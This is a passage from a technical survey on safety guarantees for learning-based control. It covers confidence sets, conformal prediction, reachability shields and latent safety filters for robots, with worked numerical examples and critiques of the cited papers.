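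Probabilistic guarantees weaken over repeated checks because small chances of failure add up. If 100 independent checks each hold with probability 0.99, all of them hold with probability 0.37. For all 100 to hold with probability 0.99, each must hold with probability 0.9999, which makes intervals based on a normal distribution about 50% wider. An agent that runs indefinitely would have to keep raising the probability required of each check. A disturbance bound taken from a quantile has the same weakness, and a single disturbance beyond the bound permanently removes the true parameters from the model set.

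Another weakness of the classical ellipsoid is that its formula treats the inputs z(t) as fixed in advance. A learning agent chooses commands based on earlier results, and its state depends on earlier disturbances in any case. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) constructs ellipsoids that allow inputs to depend on the past and are valid at all time steps at once. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) had already derived least-squares confidence sets with the same tools in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*.

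The idea resembles betting in a fair game. For each candidate θ, define a fortune that starts at 1 and grows when the residuals show a pattern that zero-mean noise would rarely produce. For the true θ, the game is at best fair, so the expected fortune never exceeds 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At each step, the set consists of all candidates whose fortune is still below 1/δ. The probability that the set ever excludes the true θ is therefore at most δ, so the designer doesn't have to divide δ among the steps.

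Baumgärtner and colleagues use a recent version of the resulting formula. Let Λ = Λ₀ + V, where Λ₀ is a small matrix that pulls the estimate slightly towards an initial guess. For a single output, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies

(θ − θ̂)ᵀΛ(θ − θ̂) ≤ c_θ² + c_v² ln(det Λ / det Λ₀) + 2c_v² ln(1/δ)

at every step. The constant c_θ limits the error of the initial guess and c_v limits the scale of the noise. The noise needs mean zero whatever happened before, and tails no heavier than a bell curve's, which includes any zero-mean noise that never exceeds c_v. The first logarithm grows as data accumulate, but only slowly.

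The table shows the width of the interval for θ when the robot repeats a command of 1 and its disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. For the time-uniform interval, the agent starts out knowing that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and uses Λ₀ = 0.04 and c_v = 0.1.

| Interval | After 100 moves | After 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Set-membership, bound 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| Set-membership, bound 0.2 | 0.204 | 0.200 |
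| Least squares, 95% at one chosen step | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
| Least squares, 95% at all steps | 0.077 | 0.009 |

The last interval is wider than the one above it partly because it holds at all steps and partly because it uses only the limit of 0.1 instead of the exact standard deviation.

Both least-squares intervals can fail if the disturbances do not average to zero. If the floor pushes the robot forward by 0.05 at every step, the estimate approaches θ + 0.05. After 100 moves, the time-uniform interval extends only 0.038 either side of that value, so it excludes the true θ. The set-membership interval still contains θ because 0.05 is within the bound. Other violations of the assumptions are easier to handle. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) constructs ellipsoids that are valid at all times when successive errors are related, and *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities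 beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends such sets to noise with heavier tails.

### The Boeing 747 comparison

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in theory and in simulation. In their convergence theorem, the set-membership set shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the amount of data, while least-squares regions shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Halving the size therefore takes twice as much data with set membership and four times as much with least squares. But the set-membership bound grows much faster with the number of variables. For 25 state variables and no inputs, its dimension factor is about 78,000, compared with 5 for the least-squares bound. In simulations of 1,000 steps with 5 to 25 variables, however, the set-membership sets did not grow much faster with dimension than the least-squares regions did.

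Set membership does not converge under Gaussian noise. If the disturbance limit is set at three standard deviations, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 1,000 disturbances exceeds it and eliminates the true parameters. Li and colleagues themselves prefer least-squares regions when disturbances are unbounded.

Li and colleagues' main simulation uses a linearised model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal motion, with four state variables, two commands and therefore 24 unknown parameters. The commands were random, and the disturbances never exceeded 2. The disturbances came either from a uniform distribution or from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, cut off at the limit. The baseline was a 90% least-squares region, the smaller of the regions given by two published formulas. Over ten random runs with each distribution, the set-membership sets were smaller than this region and shrank faster,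 both with the exact disturbance bound and with a bound that the algorithm learned from the data.

Li and colleagues also tried bounds 2, 3, 5 and 10 times too large, and report that all the variants behaved as their theory predicts. With enough data, the least-squares region must become smaller than a set with a loose bound, because only the region keeps shrinking. For the robot with a bound of 0.2, the time-uniform least-squares interval becomes narrower than the set-membership interval's minimum width after only 54 moves, even if the least-squares interval's c_v is also 0.2.

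The simulation's conditions favoured set membership in some respects. The bell curve was cut off at only two standard deviations, so disturbances still came close to the limit fairly often, about a quarter as often as uniform ones. The published least-squares formulas also contain loose constants, but these don't explain the whole difference. The robot's classical interval has no loose constants and is still nearly six times as wide as its set-membership interval after 100 moves. The result for the learned bound is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues set its safety margin using a formula of the same order with a hand-tuned factor of 0.01, rather than calculating it from their theorem, so the guarantee for learned bounds does not cover these sets.

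A second simulation measured how much the smaller sets help a controller. The controller had to make a system with one state variable follow a moving target, planning five steps ahead and staying within its limits for every model in the set. With set-membership estimation, its tracking soon matched that of a controller given the true parameters, but it took longer to do so with least-squares regions.

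### When a new policy changes the errors

Conformal sets avoid assumptions about the noise but require exchangeability, which an agent's own actions can break. Successive errors within a run are related, so designers usually treat each run as a single case and use its largest error as the score. The runs are then exchangeable only while the agent keeps the same policy, its rule for choosing actions.

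Suppose the robot's model has θ = 1.0 and the true gain is 1.2. Under a cautious policy that always commands 0.5, the model underestimates each move by 0.1 plus the disturbance, so the error is between 0 and 0.2. A radius of about 0.18 covers 90% of these errors. A bolder policy that commands 1.0 has errors between 0.1 and 0.3, and the same radius covers only 40% of them.

The problem can also be circular. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a self-driving car that calibrates its predictions on pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car. A smaller radius lets the car accelerate, and pedestrians react differently to an accelerating car, so the radius is out of date once the car uses it.

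To correct for this, they derive a limit on how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's commands, then enlarge the radius by the largest shift the planned update could cause. If the robot's designer knows that the gain is off by at most 0.2, raising the command from 0.5 to 1.0 can add at most 0.1 to the error, so a radius of 0.28 restores 90% coverage. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset, based on an assumed limit on how much the score can change between two policies. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats groups of agents, where updating the safety margins changes the behaviour those margins depend on.

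These corrections bring back the worst-case assumptions that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need Lipschitz constants for how pedestrians respond to cars, and these are as hard to justify as the constants behind the envelopes for unknown functions. The margin can also grow quickly with the planning horizon. If a difference can double at every step, it can be about a thousand times as large after ten. The first radius has to be valid from the start, so the designer picks a large one, such as 2 metres.

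Another correction uses the probability that each policy takes each action, which the agent knows exactly. Suppose a safe policy drove fast in 100 of 1,000 logged cases and slowly in the rest, with ten violations, all at high speed. Its violation rate is 1%. To estimate the rate for a new policy that drives fast 40% of the time, the agent gives each fast case four times the weight, which yields 4%.

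*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) points out a problem with this calculation. If an agent estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the boldest that looks safe, it tends to pick one whose risk the data happened to underestimate. For the same reason, conformal sets that are valid for any policy fixed in advance lose their guarantee when the agent uses them to choose the policy. The paper's method caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the safe policy's. The method starts near the safe policy and raises the cap only while a conservative risk estimate stays within the user's tolerance. If the procedure meets a stability condition, the expected loss also stays within that tolerance.

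The method assumes a stationary environment, so it does not cover pedestrians who gradually learn to exploit cautious cars. It also rules out entirely new actions, because it caps each action's probability at a multiple of the safe policy's probability, which is zero for any action that policy never takes.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction extends in theory to any joint distribution of the data. The general version requires far too much computation to use, but the paper derives practical algorithms for some of the data shifts that agents cause. Adaptive conformal methods adjust the radius after each miss, but their guarantees are averaged over time, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note. A car with 90% average coverage could therefore have all its misses at one busy junction.

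### Set membership for unbounded noise

Several methods from 2026 combine sets with probabilities. Brändle and colleagues' stochastic set-membership estimator, from April, limits the average squared disturbance over the whole dataset rather than each disturbance separately. It keeps every parameter value whose residuals stay within that limit. Single disturbances can then be arbitrarily large.

Take one state variable and Gaussian disturbances with standard deviation σ. For N transitions, the limit is

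σ²(1 + κ/√N)², with κ = 1 + √(2 ln(2/δ)).

For 95% confidence, κ is about 3.7. The average squared disturbance may therefore be up to 1.88 times its expected value after 100 transitions, and up to 1.08 times after 10,000. The set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate. It contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ at each sample size separately. If an agent uses the set at every step, the probability of at least one failure can again grow with the number of steps.

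The set converges slowly. Its size is at most of order N^(−1/4), so halving it can take 16 times as much data. If the robot repeats a command of 1 and its disturbances are Gaussian with the same standard deviation as before, its interval is about 0.11 wide after 100 moves and 0.03 after 10,000. In a simulation with three unknown parameters, the volume of the set fell about a thousandfold between 1,000 and 10 million transitions, which suggests that the proved rate is close to the actual rate.

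In return, the method works for any model that is linear in its parameters, including models with nonlinear features, and controllers can use the set directly. When Brändle and colleagues designed controllers for a linear system this way, the controllers approached the best possible one as data accumulated. Controllers designed with a least-squares ellipsoid approached it faster, but the ellipsoid's formula applies only to linear systems and does not indicate when the noise is larger than assumed.

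### Conformal bounds on reachable states

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (February 2026), Ma, Kantaros and colleagues certify a policy for a system with unknown dynamics. They train a neural network to predict the next state and run it forward for K steps under the policy. Calibration runs on the real system give a conformal radius for each step, which defines a ball around that step's predicted state. If no ball contains an unsafe state, the starting state counts as verified.

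They combine the steps in two ways. The first method divides the failure rate α equally among the steps. With α = 0.1 and 50 steps, each step gets 0.002, so with 1,000 calibration runs the radius at each step is the second-largest error at that step. With the same number of runs and more than 100 steps, the quantile rule would give an infinite radius. The second method uses one score for the whole run, a weighted maximum of the errors at all steps. The two methods gave nearly the same result in most of the experiments.

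To turn verified states into a safety probability, Ma and colleagues test N fresh starting states. If a fraction v of them passes, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at no less than

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/2N))(1 − α)(1 − δ).

They used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so even if every starting state passes, the certificate cannot exceed 83%.

The theorem also assumes conformal coverage for every fixed starting state, but the standard quantile rule provides it only on average over starting states. Average coverage is enough for a simpler argument. A run can be unsafe only if its starting state fails the test or its errors exceed the radii, so the probability of safety is at least v − α, apart from sampling error.

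Ma and colleagues compared their training method with five others from safe reinforcement learning on seven simulated tasks. On a cart balancing a pole, their method gave a useful certificate for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the others did beyond 20. Two of the others matched it on some drone tasks, but only because those methods' drones had learned to stay almost in place. Ma and colleagues say the main open problem is the assumption that the agent observes its state perfectly.

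### Conformal bounds on the state estimate

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (August 2026) address hidden states in a system with known dynamics. They measure the true state during calibration, so they can record the largest error of the agent's state estimate in each run. The quantile rule then gives a radius that covers the error at every sampling time of a new run with probability at least 1 − α.

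The safety filter enlarges each obstacle by this radius, plus an allowance for how much the error can grow between samples. It then computes a control barrier-value function, which gives the safety margin the agent can maintain from each estimated state for the rest of the run against the worst admissible disturbances. While the agent runs, the filter picks the safe command closest to the one the agent proposed. If the assumed limits on error growth hold, the true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

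Jahanshahi and Chen simulated a point that moves among circular obstacles and measures only its position, with an error of up to 0.1 along each axis. With 500 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the radius was 0.0742 and observed safety exceeded 95%. Because the radius affects the filter and the filter affects the agent's behaviour, they repeat the calibration until the radius settles. In this example the command cancels out of the estimation error, so the simulation does not test how well repeated calibration handles a change of policy.

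The example also shows how much a conformal radius can depend on the noise during calibration. The estimator never corrects its velocity estimate from the sensor readings, so the effect of a steady disturbance builds up. Within the stated limits, disturbances of 0.1 and sensor errors of 0.1 on both axes can produce a combined error of 0.84 in five seconds, 11 times the conformal radius. The calibration runs drew their noise at random, and random disturbances largely cancel. A steady disturbance of 0.1 along one axis would take the velocity error past the radius in about three quarters of a second.

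Some of the printed constants are also too small for the theorem to apply strictly. For example, the limit on the combined sensor error is 0.1315, but errors of 0.1 on both axes combine to 0.141.

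## Shields built on reachable sets

Jahanshahi and Chen's filter uses a bound on the agent's error to decide what to do with its next command. Shields do the same with set-membership bounds. A shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces those it cannot certify as safe. The agent can be a neural network trained by any method, because the safety proof covers only the actions the shield lets through. To check an action, the shield computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps, under any admissible disturbance and model.

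### The test for an action

Let X be the set of possible states, Θ the model set and W the set of admissible disturbances. An action passes if it meets two conditions:

- For every state in X, every model in Θ and every disturbance in W, the next state is harmless.
- From all of those next states, the agent still has a fallback that keeps the system out of harm from then on.

Suppose the robot's position lies in [1.8, 2.1] and its gain in [0.85, 0.90]. The wall is at 3.0 and the disturbance is at most 0.1. An agent that used the midpoints, 1.95 and 0.875, would expect a command of 1 to move the robot to about 2.83. The shield adds the highest position, the highest gain and the largest disturbance to get 2.1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.1, which is past the wall, so it blocks the command.

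A command of 0.8 reaches at most 2.1 + 0.72 + 0.1 = 2.92, which meets the first condition. For the second, suppose the robot can then reverse with a command of −0.2. The worst case is now the lowest gain, because a weak response moves the robot back the least. The highest possible position is 2.92 − 0.17 + 0.1 = 2.85. Each further command of −0.2 lowers it by another 0.07, so the fallback works for as long as there is free space behind the robot. The command of 0.8 passes. (Standing still would not have been a valid fallback, since a disturbance of 0.1 could push the robot from 2.92 to 3.02.)

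The figure of 2.85 is slightly too high because it uses a gain of 0.90 on the way out and 0.85 on the way back, although the gain is constant. With one gain for both steps, the worst case is 2.84. Most multi-step methods allow this kind of looseness because tracking a single model through all the steps takes more computation.

### Why a fallback must remain

If the agent checks only that the next state is safe, it can enter a safe state from which it cannot avoid an unsafe one. Suppose the robot that coasts for half the distance it has just covered has a gain of 1, a strongest reverse command of −0.2 and no disturbances. From rest at 2.1, a command of 0.8 takes it to 2.9, which is safe. It then coasts another 0.4, and the agent can take back at most 0.2, so the robot reaches at least 3.1, which is unsafe.

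Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, set two requirements for the domain of a fallback controller, which is the set of states in which it has an action available. Every state in the domain must be safe, and every state that a fallback action could lead to must also be in the domain. The shield allows the agent's action if all possible next states lie in the domain, and otherwise applies a fallback action.

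The shield keeps the system safe at every step, which can be shown by induction. The system starts in the domain, which contains no harmful states. If it is in the domain at step t, the shield applies either an action that passed the test or a fallback action, and both lead into the domain at step t+1. When the model is known, the backward calculation by Bertsekas and Rhodes is one way to find such a domain.

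Jin and colleagues assume that the agent knows its state. If it knows only a set of possible states, a single command has to be safe for all of them. Suppose a robot with a gain of 1 is in a corridor with walls at 0 and 3, and its position could be anywhere from 0.05 to 2.95. To stay safe, the robot needs a command of at least 0.05 if it is at 0.05 and at most −0.05 if it is at 2.95. No command meets both requirements, so the agent has no safe action, even though each position in the set has one.

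New information cannot invalidate a fallback plan that the shield has verified for a set, because the next sensor reading can only remove states from the predicted set and new transitions can only remove models. The agent can therefore keep following its last verified plan if the shield fails to find a new one in time. When parameters can drift, this works only if the shield widened the model set for the later steps in advance.

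### What replaces a blocked action

Jin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correction. Action masking computes all the safe actions and lets the agent choose only among them. Action replacement substitutes an action already known to be safe, often the fallback. Action projection finds the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. When the robot's agent proposes a command of 1, replacement might make the robot reverse with a command of −0.2, while projection would reduce the command to just under 0.89.

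The choice of replacement affects performance, because an action that differs greatly from the agent's proposal can prevent the agent from finishing its task. Jin and colleagues also warn that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment may make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield predicts several steps ahead. If the agent's policy would become unsafe within that horizon, the shield simulates possible courses of action, including its own future corrections, and picks the action with the best expected reward. In simulated grid worlds, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best path.

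### Predicting several steps from data

A fallback that takes several steps requires a reachable set for each of them. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* computes these sets from recorded transitions, without a given model. Its first step is the zonotope of matrices described earlier, or matrix zonotope, which contains every linear model consistent with the data and the disturbance bound. Call this set M. If R(k) is the set of states after k steps and U(k) the set of actions under consideration, the next set is

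R(k+1) = M(R(k) × U(k)) + W

The product R(k) × U(k) pairs every state in R(k) with every action in U(k), and M applies every model it contains to each pair. The induction proof for set-membership filters also works here because M contains the true model.

To multiply M by the state-action set, the algorithm combines the centre and every generator of one with the centre and every generator of the other, so the number of generators grows quickly. The paper's linear example has five state variables and 30 recorded transitions, which give M 30 generators. The initial states and actions together have six. The reachable set has 217 generators after one step and would have more than 200,000 after three.

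The algorithm therefore has to reduce the number of generators at each step. Xie (2026), in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, finds the usual reduction techniques too conservative for sets computed from data. Changing the coordinate system before the reduction made the volumes about ten times smaller with a similar number of generators. In five dimensions, that corresponds to widths only about 37% smaller.

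The sets would grow with the horizon even without reduction, because each step adds a new disturbance. Suppose the robot plans four commands of 0.2. Each command widens its position interval by 0.2 for the disturbance and 0.01 for the uncertain gain, so the interval grows from 0.3 to 1.14. The highest possible position is 3.22, and the shield rejects the plan. The robot would get a sensor reading after every step and could turn back early enough, but the calculation doesn't use future readings. Shields therefore usually verify a short plan followed by a fallback, let the agent carry out only the first action, and then repeat the calculation.

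Model uncertainty can make the reachable set grow much faster when the uncertain parameter multiplies the state. If x(t+1) = ax(t) with a between 0.9 and 1.1, a state that starts at exactly 1 could be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 after ten steps, even without any disturbance.

On the five-variable system, the basic method took 8 milliseconds, nearly as fast as calculating with the true model. The constrained version, which removes models that contradict the data, took 12 seconds. Adding the knowledge that some variables do not affect each other gave the tightest sets but took 20 seconds. The sets from all three versions contained the true reachable sets, but only the basic version was fast enough to check a robot's actions several times a second.

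### Nonlinear dynamics

The same paper shows that the computed sets can miss reachable states when the model has the wrong form. This happened with the linear method on a simulated nonlinear chemical reactor, because M contained every linear model that fitted the data but not the reactor's true, nonlinear model.

For nonlinear systems, the paper replaces the set of models with one fitted model and bounds on its error. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

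1. It fits a linear model to the data by least squares, centred on the current set of states and actions.
2. It calculates the fitted model's error on every recorded transition and takes the range from the smallest to the largest, widened by the disturbance bound.
3. It adds an allowance for points between the recorded ones. This depends on a Lipschitz constant L and a covering radius δ, which is a distance within which every point in the region has a recorded neighbour.

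The next reachable set is the fitted model's prediction for the current set, plus the disturbance, the range of errors and the allowance.

The printed allowance of Lδ/2 in each direction is too small for the proof, because the dynamics can change by up to Lδ between a data point and a point at distance δ. With L = 2 and δ = 0.05, the true value could differ from the nearest recorded one by 0.1, but the allowance covers only 0.05. The fitted model's prediction also changes between the two points, and the proof omits this change. A larger allowance would repair the theorem but make the sets larger.

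The paper also calls L and δ non-trivial to determine in practice. It suggests estimating L as the steepest slope between any two recorded points, but this gives only a lower bound on its true value.

In a test with a small physical car, the algorithm used data from earlier drives to predict the set of positions the car could reach one step ahead, and these sets contained the path the car took. A shield needs predictions that remain valid until the car has stopped, which is harder to achieve.

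### A safety layer for an unknown robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) used this algorithm to build a shield for an agent that learns to navigate by reinforcement learning. Neither the agent nor the shield starts with a model of the robot. Before training, the robot executes random commands in an empty space for 500 time steps, and the shield uses these data for all its predictions.

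At each step, the agent uses a group of neural networks, which it trains as it operates, to predict what will happen and propose a plan. The shield computes the plan's reachable sets and checks whether any of them touches an obstacle. For each check, it solves a linear program whose result exceeds 1 exactly when the reachable set and the obstacle are disjoint. The shield also calculates how this result changes with each command in the plan, and uses that to adjust the commands step by step until the sets are clear of the obstacle. The adjusted plan must end with the robot at a standstill. If the shield does not find such a plan within one time step, the robot continues with its previous safe plan.

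The safety proof follows the fallback argument. The robot starts at a standstill in a safe place. If it has a safe plan that ends in a stop, then at the next step it either gets a new one or finishes the old one. The proof doesn't depend on the accuracy of the neural networks. A bad world model can make the agent propose useless plans, but the shield checks those plans using its own reachable sets. Shields appeal for agents with learned models mainly because nobody has to bound the error of the large network.

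Selim and colleagues compared their layer with three other safety methods and with an unprotected agent, all in simulation:

| Method | Wheeled robot: reached goal / collided | Quadrotor: reached goal / collided | Six-rotor drone in wind: collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim and colleagues' layer | 57% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 0% |
| Trajectory safeguard (uses a robot model) | 52% / 0% | 66% / 0% | 2% |
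| Learned linear safety signal | 53% / 0% | 59% / 0% | 7% |
| Learned intervention rule | 48% / 7.3% | 61% / 9.2% | 14% |
| No protection | 42% / 48% | 54% / 59% | 63% |

The layer was the only method without collisions on all three robots, and it also reached the goal most often. However, 43% of the wheeled robot's runs ended without a collision or a success, presumably because time ran out. For the unprotected robot, the figure was 10%. About two thirds of the prevented crashes therefore seem to have become timeouts. (The unprotected quadrotor's rates add up to 113%, although a run should end at the goal or at a crash, so they can't both describe the same set of runs.)

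Computation took 50 to 72 milliseconds on average, within the 100 available. On the six-rotor drone, the time varied by about 35 milliseconds around its average, so some searches probably exceeded the limit and left the drone following its previous plan.

The guarantee is weaker than it might seem from the results. Selim and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant from the data and use the same half-sized allowance. They chose 500 data points because that number was enough in their tests. The wheeled robot's motion depends on at least three variables, its heading and two commands, and 500 points in three dimensions are equivalent to a grid with about eight points per side.

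The proof also assumes that a stopped robot stays exactly where it is, but the model adds a disturbance at every step. This assumption suits a wheeled robot with good brakes better than a drone hovering in wind. The shield also checks positions only at the time steps. The quadrotor flew at up to 7.9 metres per second with ten checks per second, so it could travel 0.79 metres between checks, enough to pass through a thin obstacle.

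The layer assumes perfect perception and stationary obstacles. An agent with an uncertain position could start the calculation from its whole set of possible states, but Selim and colleagues left perception errors to future work.

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) placed the same kind of layer around a large language model that proposes a robot's low-level commands from a text instruction, and tested it in simulation and on real robots. A shield suits this setup because nobody can predict what commands a language model will produce. The assumptions about braking, sensing and static obstacles are the same as before. To save computation, the layer checks a plan only when the robot is within a set distance of an obstacle. That distance must be at least the farthest the robot could travel before the next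 check, plus its braking distance.

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) uses zonotopes to compute both the states a drone can reach and the states from which it can reach a given state. The method first approximates the drone's dynamics with a linear model, so its sets are sound only if the disturbance bound also covers the approximation error.

### Projecting onto the nearest safe action

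Selim and colleagues' layer must recompute the reachable sets after every adjustment to the plan. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by computing one reachable set for all available actions and tracking which part of the set each action leads to.

For the robot, write the command as u = 0.5 + 0.5α, where α ranges from −1 to 1. This covers all commands from 0 to 1. With position, gain and disturbance as before, the highest possible next position is

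2.1 + 0.9(0.5 + 0.5α) + 0.1 = 2.65 + 0.45α

It stays at or below 3.0 if α is at most 0.77. If the agent proposes a command of 1, for which α = 1, the shield replaces it with the nearest safe command, which is just under 0.89.

In a nonlinear system, the formula for the next state contains products and powers of α. Ordinary zonotopes cannot represent these, so Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of weights and can have curved boundaries. The weights for disturbances and approximation errors stay separate from those for the action, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe for every value of the disturbance and error weights. The safe actions may form separate regions, such as steering left or right of an obstacle. Finding the nearest safe action then becomes a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The method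 also accounts for the time between steps and the size of the robot's body.

Unlike Selim and colleagues' layer, this approach needs a model. For their hardware test, Kochdumper and colleagues compared a standard model of a small racing car with recordings of the real car. They then chose disturbance and sensor-error bounds large enough for the model to reproduce everything they had recorded. The bounds may not cover behavior that the recordings missed.

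They trained the agent without a shield on four simulated maps and ran it on a slightly different real course. Without the shield, the car crashed into an obstacle. With it, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. The shield projected two seconds ahead, and each projection took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's own computer.

A larger simulated test used 2,000 recorded or designed traffic scenarios. The shield assumed that other cars might do anything the traffic rules allow:

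| Agent | Collisions | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 10 | 1,907 |
| With shield | 0 | 1,925 |

Here the shield slightly increased the number of successes. The unprotected agent was already fairly safe, so the shield rarely had to prevent a collision. In another test, a quadrotor flew through 100 simulated tunnels full of obstacles. The shield changed the agent's command in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps (88%), so it largely determined where the robot went. The trajectory safeguard that Selim and colleagues also tested intervened just as often, but its corrections were about 8% larger on average.

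Kochdumper and colleagues also trained a quadrotor with the shield on. The quadrotor broke no safety constraints during training, and training converged after 400,000 steps. An agent trained with a penalty for violations instead of the shield needed 2 million steps and still entered the unsafe region after training.

The basic shield guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon, which was 0.8 seconds in the traffic test. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs almost two seconds to stop, so a plan could be safe for 0.8 seconds and still end in a state where a crash is unavoidable. Kochdumper and colleagues say that lasting safety requires either a separate fail-safe planner or plans that end in a safe stop. The absence of collisions in 2,000 scenarios is encouraging, but the induction argument does not apply without one of these additions.

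### Safety filters on latent world models

All these shields describe harm as a region of a known state space, which many tasks do not allow. For example, a robot playing Jenga from camera images has to pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. To use such a shield, it would need bounds on the position, weight and friction of every block. Latent safety filters instead work inside a learned world model that compresses images into a latent state z.

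The filter has a learned failure score ℓ(z), which is negative when z represents a failure such as a fallen tower. It also learns a safety value. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, this value satisfies

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V(z′) that any action can achieve,

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. V(z) is therefore the lowest score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible. States with a positive value correspond to the domain of a fallback controller, and the actions that achieve the highest value are the fallback. While the robot runs, the filter lets the agent's action through if the predicted next state has a value above a small margin. Otherwise, it applies the fallback action.

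The weak point is that every quantity comes from the world model's predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data never showed the car entering one of these regions. When the world model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car enter the region.

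Seo and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar transitions as failures too. They train 5 or 10 additional networks to predict the next latent state, each as a bell-shaped distribution, and measure their disagreement by

D = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, D is zero, even if that distribution is wide because the outcome is random. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, the average of these distributions is much wider than any one of them, so D is large. The filter counts a transition as a failure when D exceeds a threshold, so the fallback learns to avoid situations that the model has not been trained to predict well.

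Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction. For each held-out trajectory, they find the level of D that all but a small fraction of its transitions stay below, then apply the quantile rule to these levels. A new trajectory from the same distribution will, with at least the chosen probability, have all but that small fraction of its transitions below the threshold.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but not how many unfamiliar ones the filter misses. A measure that returned the same value for every transition would satisfy the guarantee and never detect anything. Detection depends on whether the networks disagree in unfamiliar situations, and the example of the skidding robot showed that they may not.

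In the car simulation they often did disagree. When a failure region was entirely absent from the training data, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%.

A harder simulated task required a robot arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

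| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Also avoids high D | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Also avoids high total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The measure D gave the most successes and halved the failure rate, though one run in five still failed. Using the networks' total variance instead led to slightly fewer failures than D but many more timeouts, because total variance also rises with ordinary randomness.

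Seo and colleagues tested their filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They trained the world model on 720 trajectories, including 90 failures, and then replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with their filter than with one that considered only known failures. When a person controlled the arm, the filter still allowed the careful movements the game requires and intervened when the person tried erratic ones.

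Seo and colleagues say that the filter does not guarantee zero failures. The conformal guarantee covers only the detector, and reinforcement learning only approximates the safety value and the fallback. The filter also plans for expected outcomes rather than the worst case. Predictions can be inaccurate even for familiar transitions. The filter also changes the robot's policy, which can break exchangeability.

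## Shields built on sets of beliefs

A shield that uses reachable sets has to guard equally against every state in the set. This works well for a position sensor that never errs by more than 0.2, but less well for a neural network that estimates the agent's state from camera images. Such a network is usually right but occasionally very wrong, so after almost any image, almost any state is possible. If the shield guards against all of them, it may have to block every action.

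An alternative is to keep track of how likely each state is. Most work on this concerns POMDPs with a finite number of states, actions and readings. The agent's belief b is then a probability distribution over the states. After taking action a and getting reading o, the agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

y(s′) = sum over s of T(s, a, s′) b(s)

b′(s′) = y(s′) Z(o | s′) / (sum of y(s″) Z(o | s″) over all states s″)

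Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and Z(o | s′) is the probability of reading o in state s′. The two lines repeat the prediction and correction steps, using probabilities instead of sets.

The new belief is only as accurate as T and Z. If the agent knows Z only to within intervals, each admissible Z gives a different belief, so the agent has to keep a set of beliefs. A POMDP with such intervals is an interval POMDP.

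### Three shields on one scale

Let φ(a, b) be the probability, under belief b, that action a is safe. A shield can permit a if φ(a, b) is at least some threshold β for every belief b in a set. The size of that set determines how cautious the shield is.

The smallest set a shield can use contains a single belief, calculated from the best available estimate of Z. At the other extreme, the agent keeps only a list of the states it could be in and ignores their probabilities. This is equivalent to using every distribution over the listed states, including the one that puts all its weight on the worst state, so an action passes only if it is safe in every listed state. A state with probability 0.49 then counts the same as one with probability 0.0001. The sets of beliefs from an interval POMDP lie between these two extremes.

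### Lists of possible states

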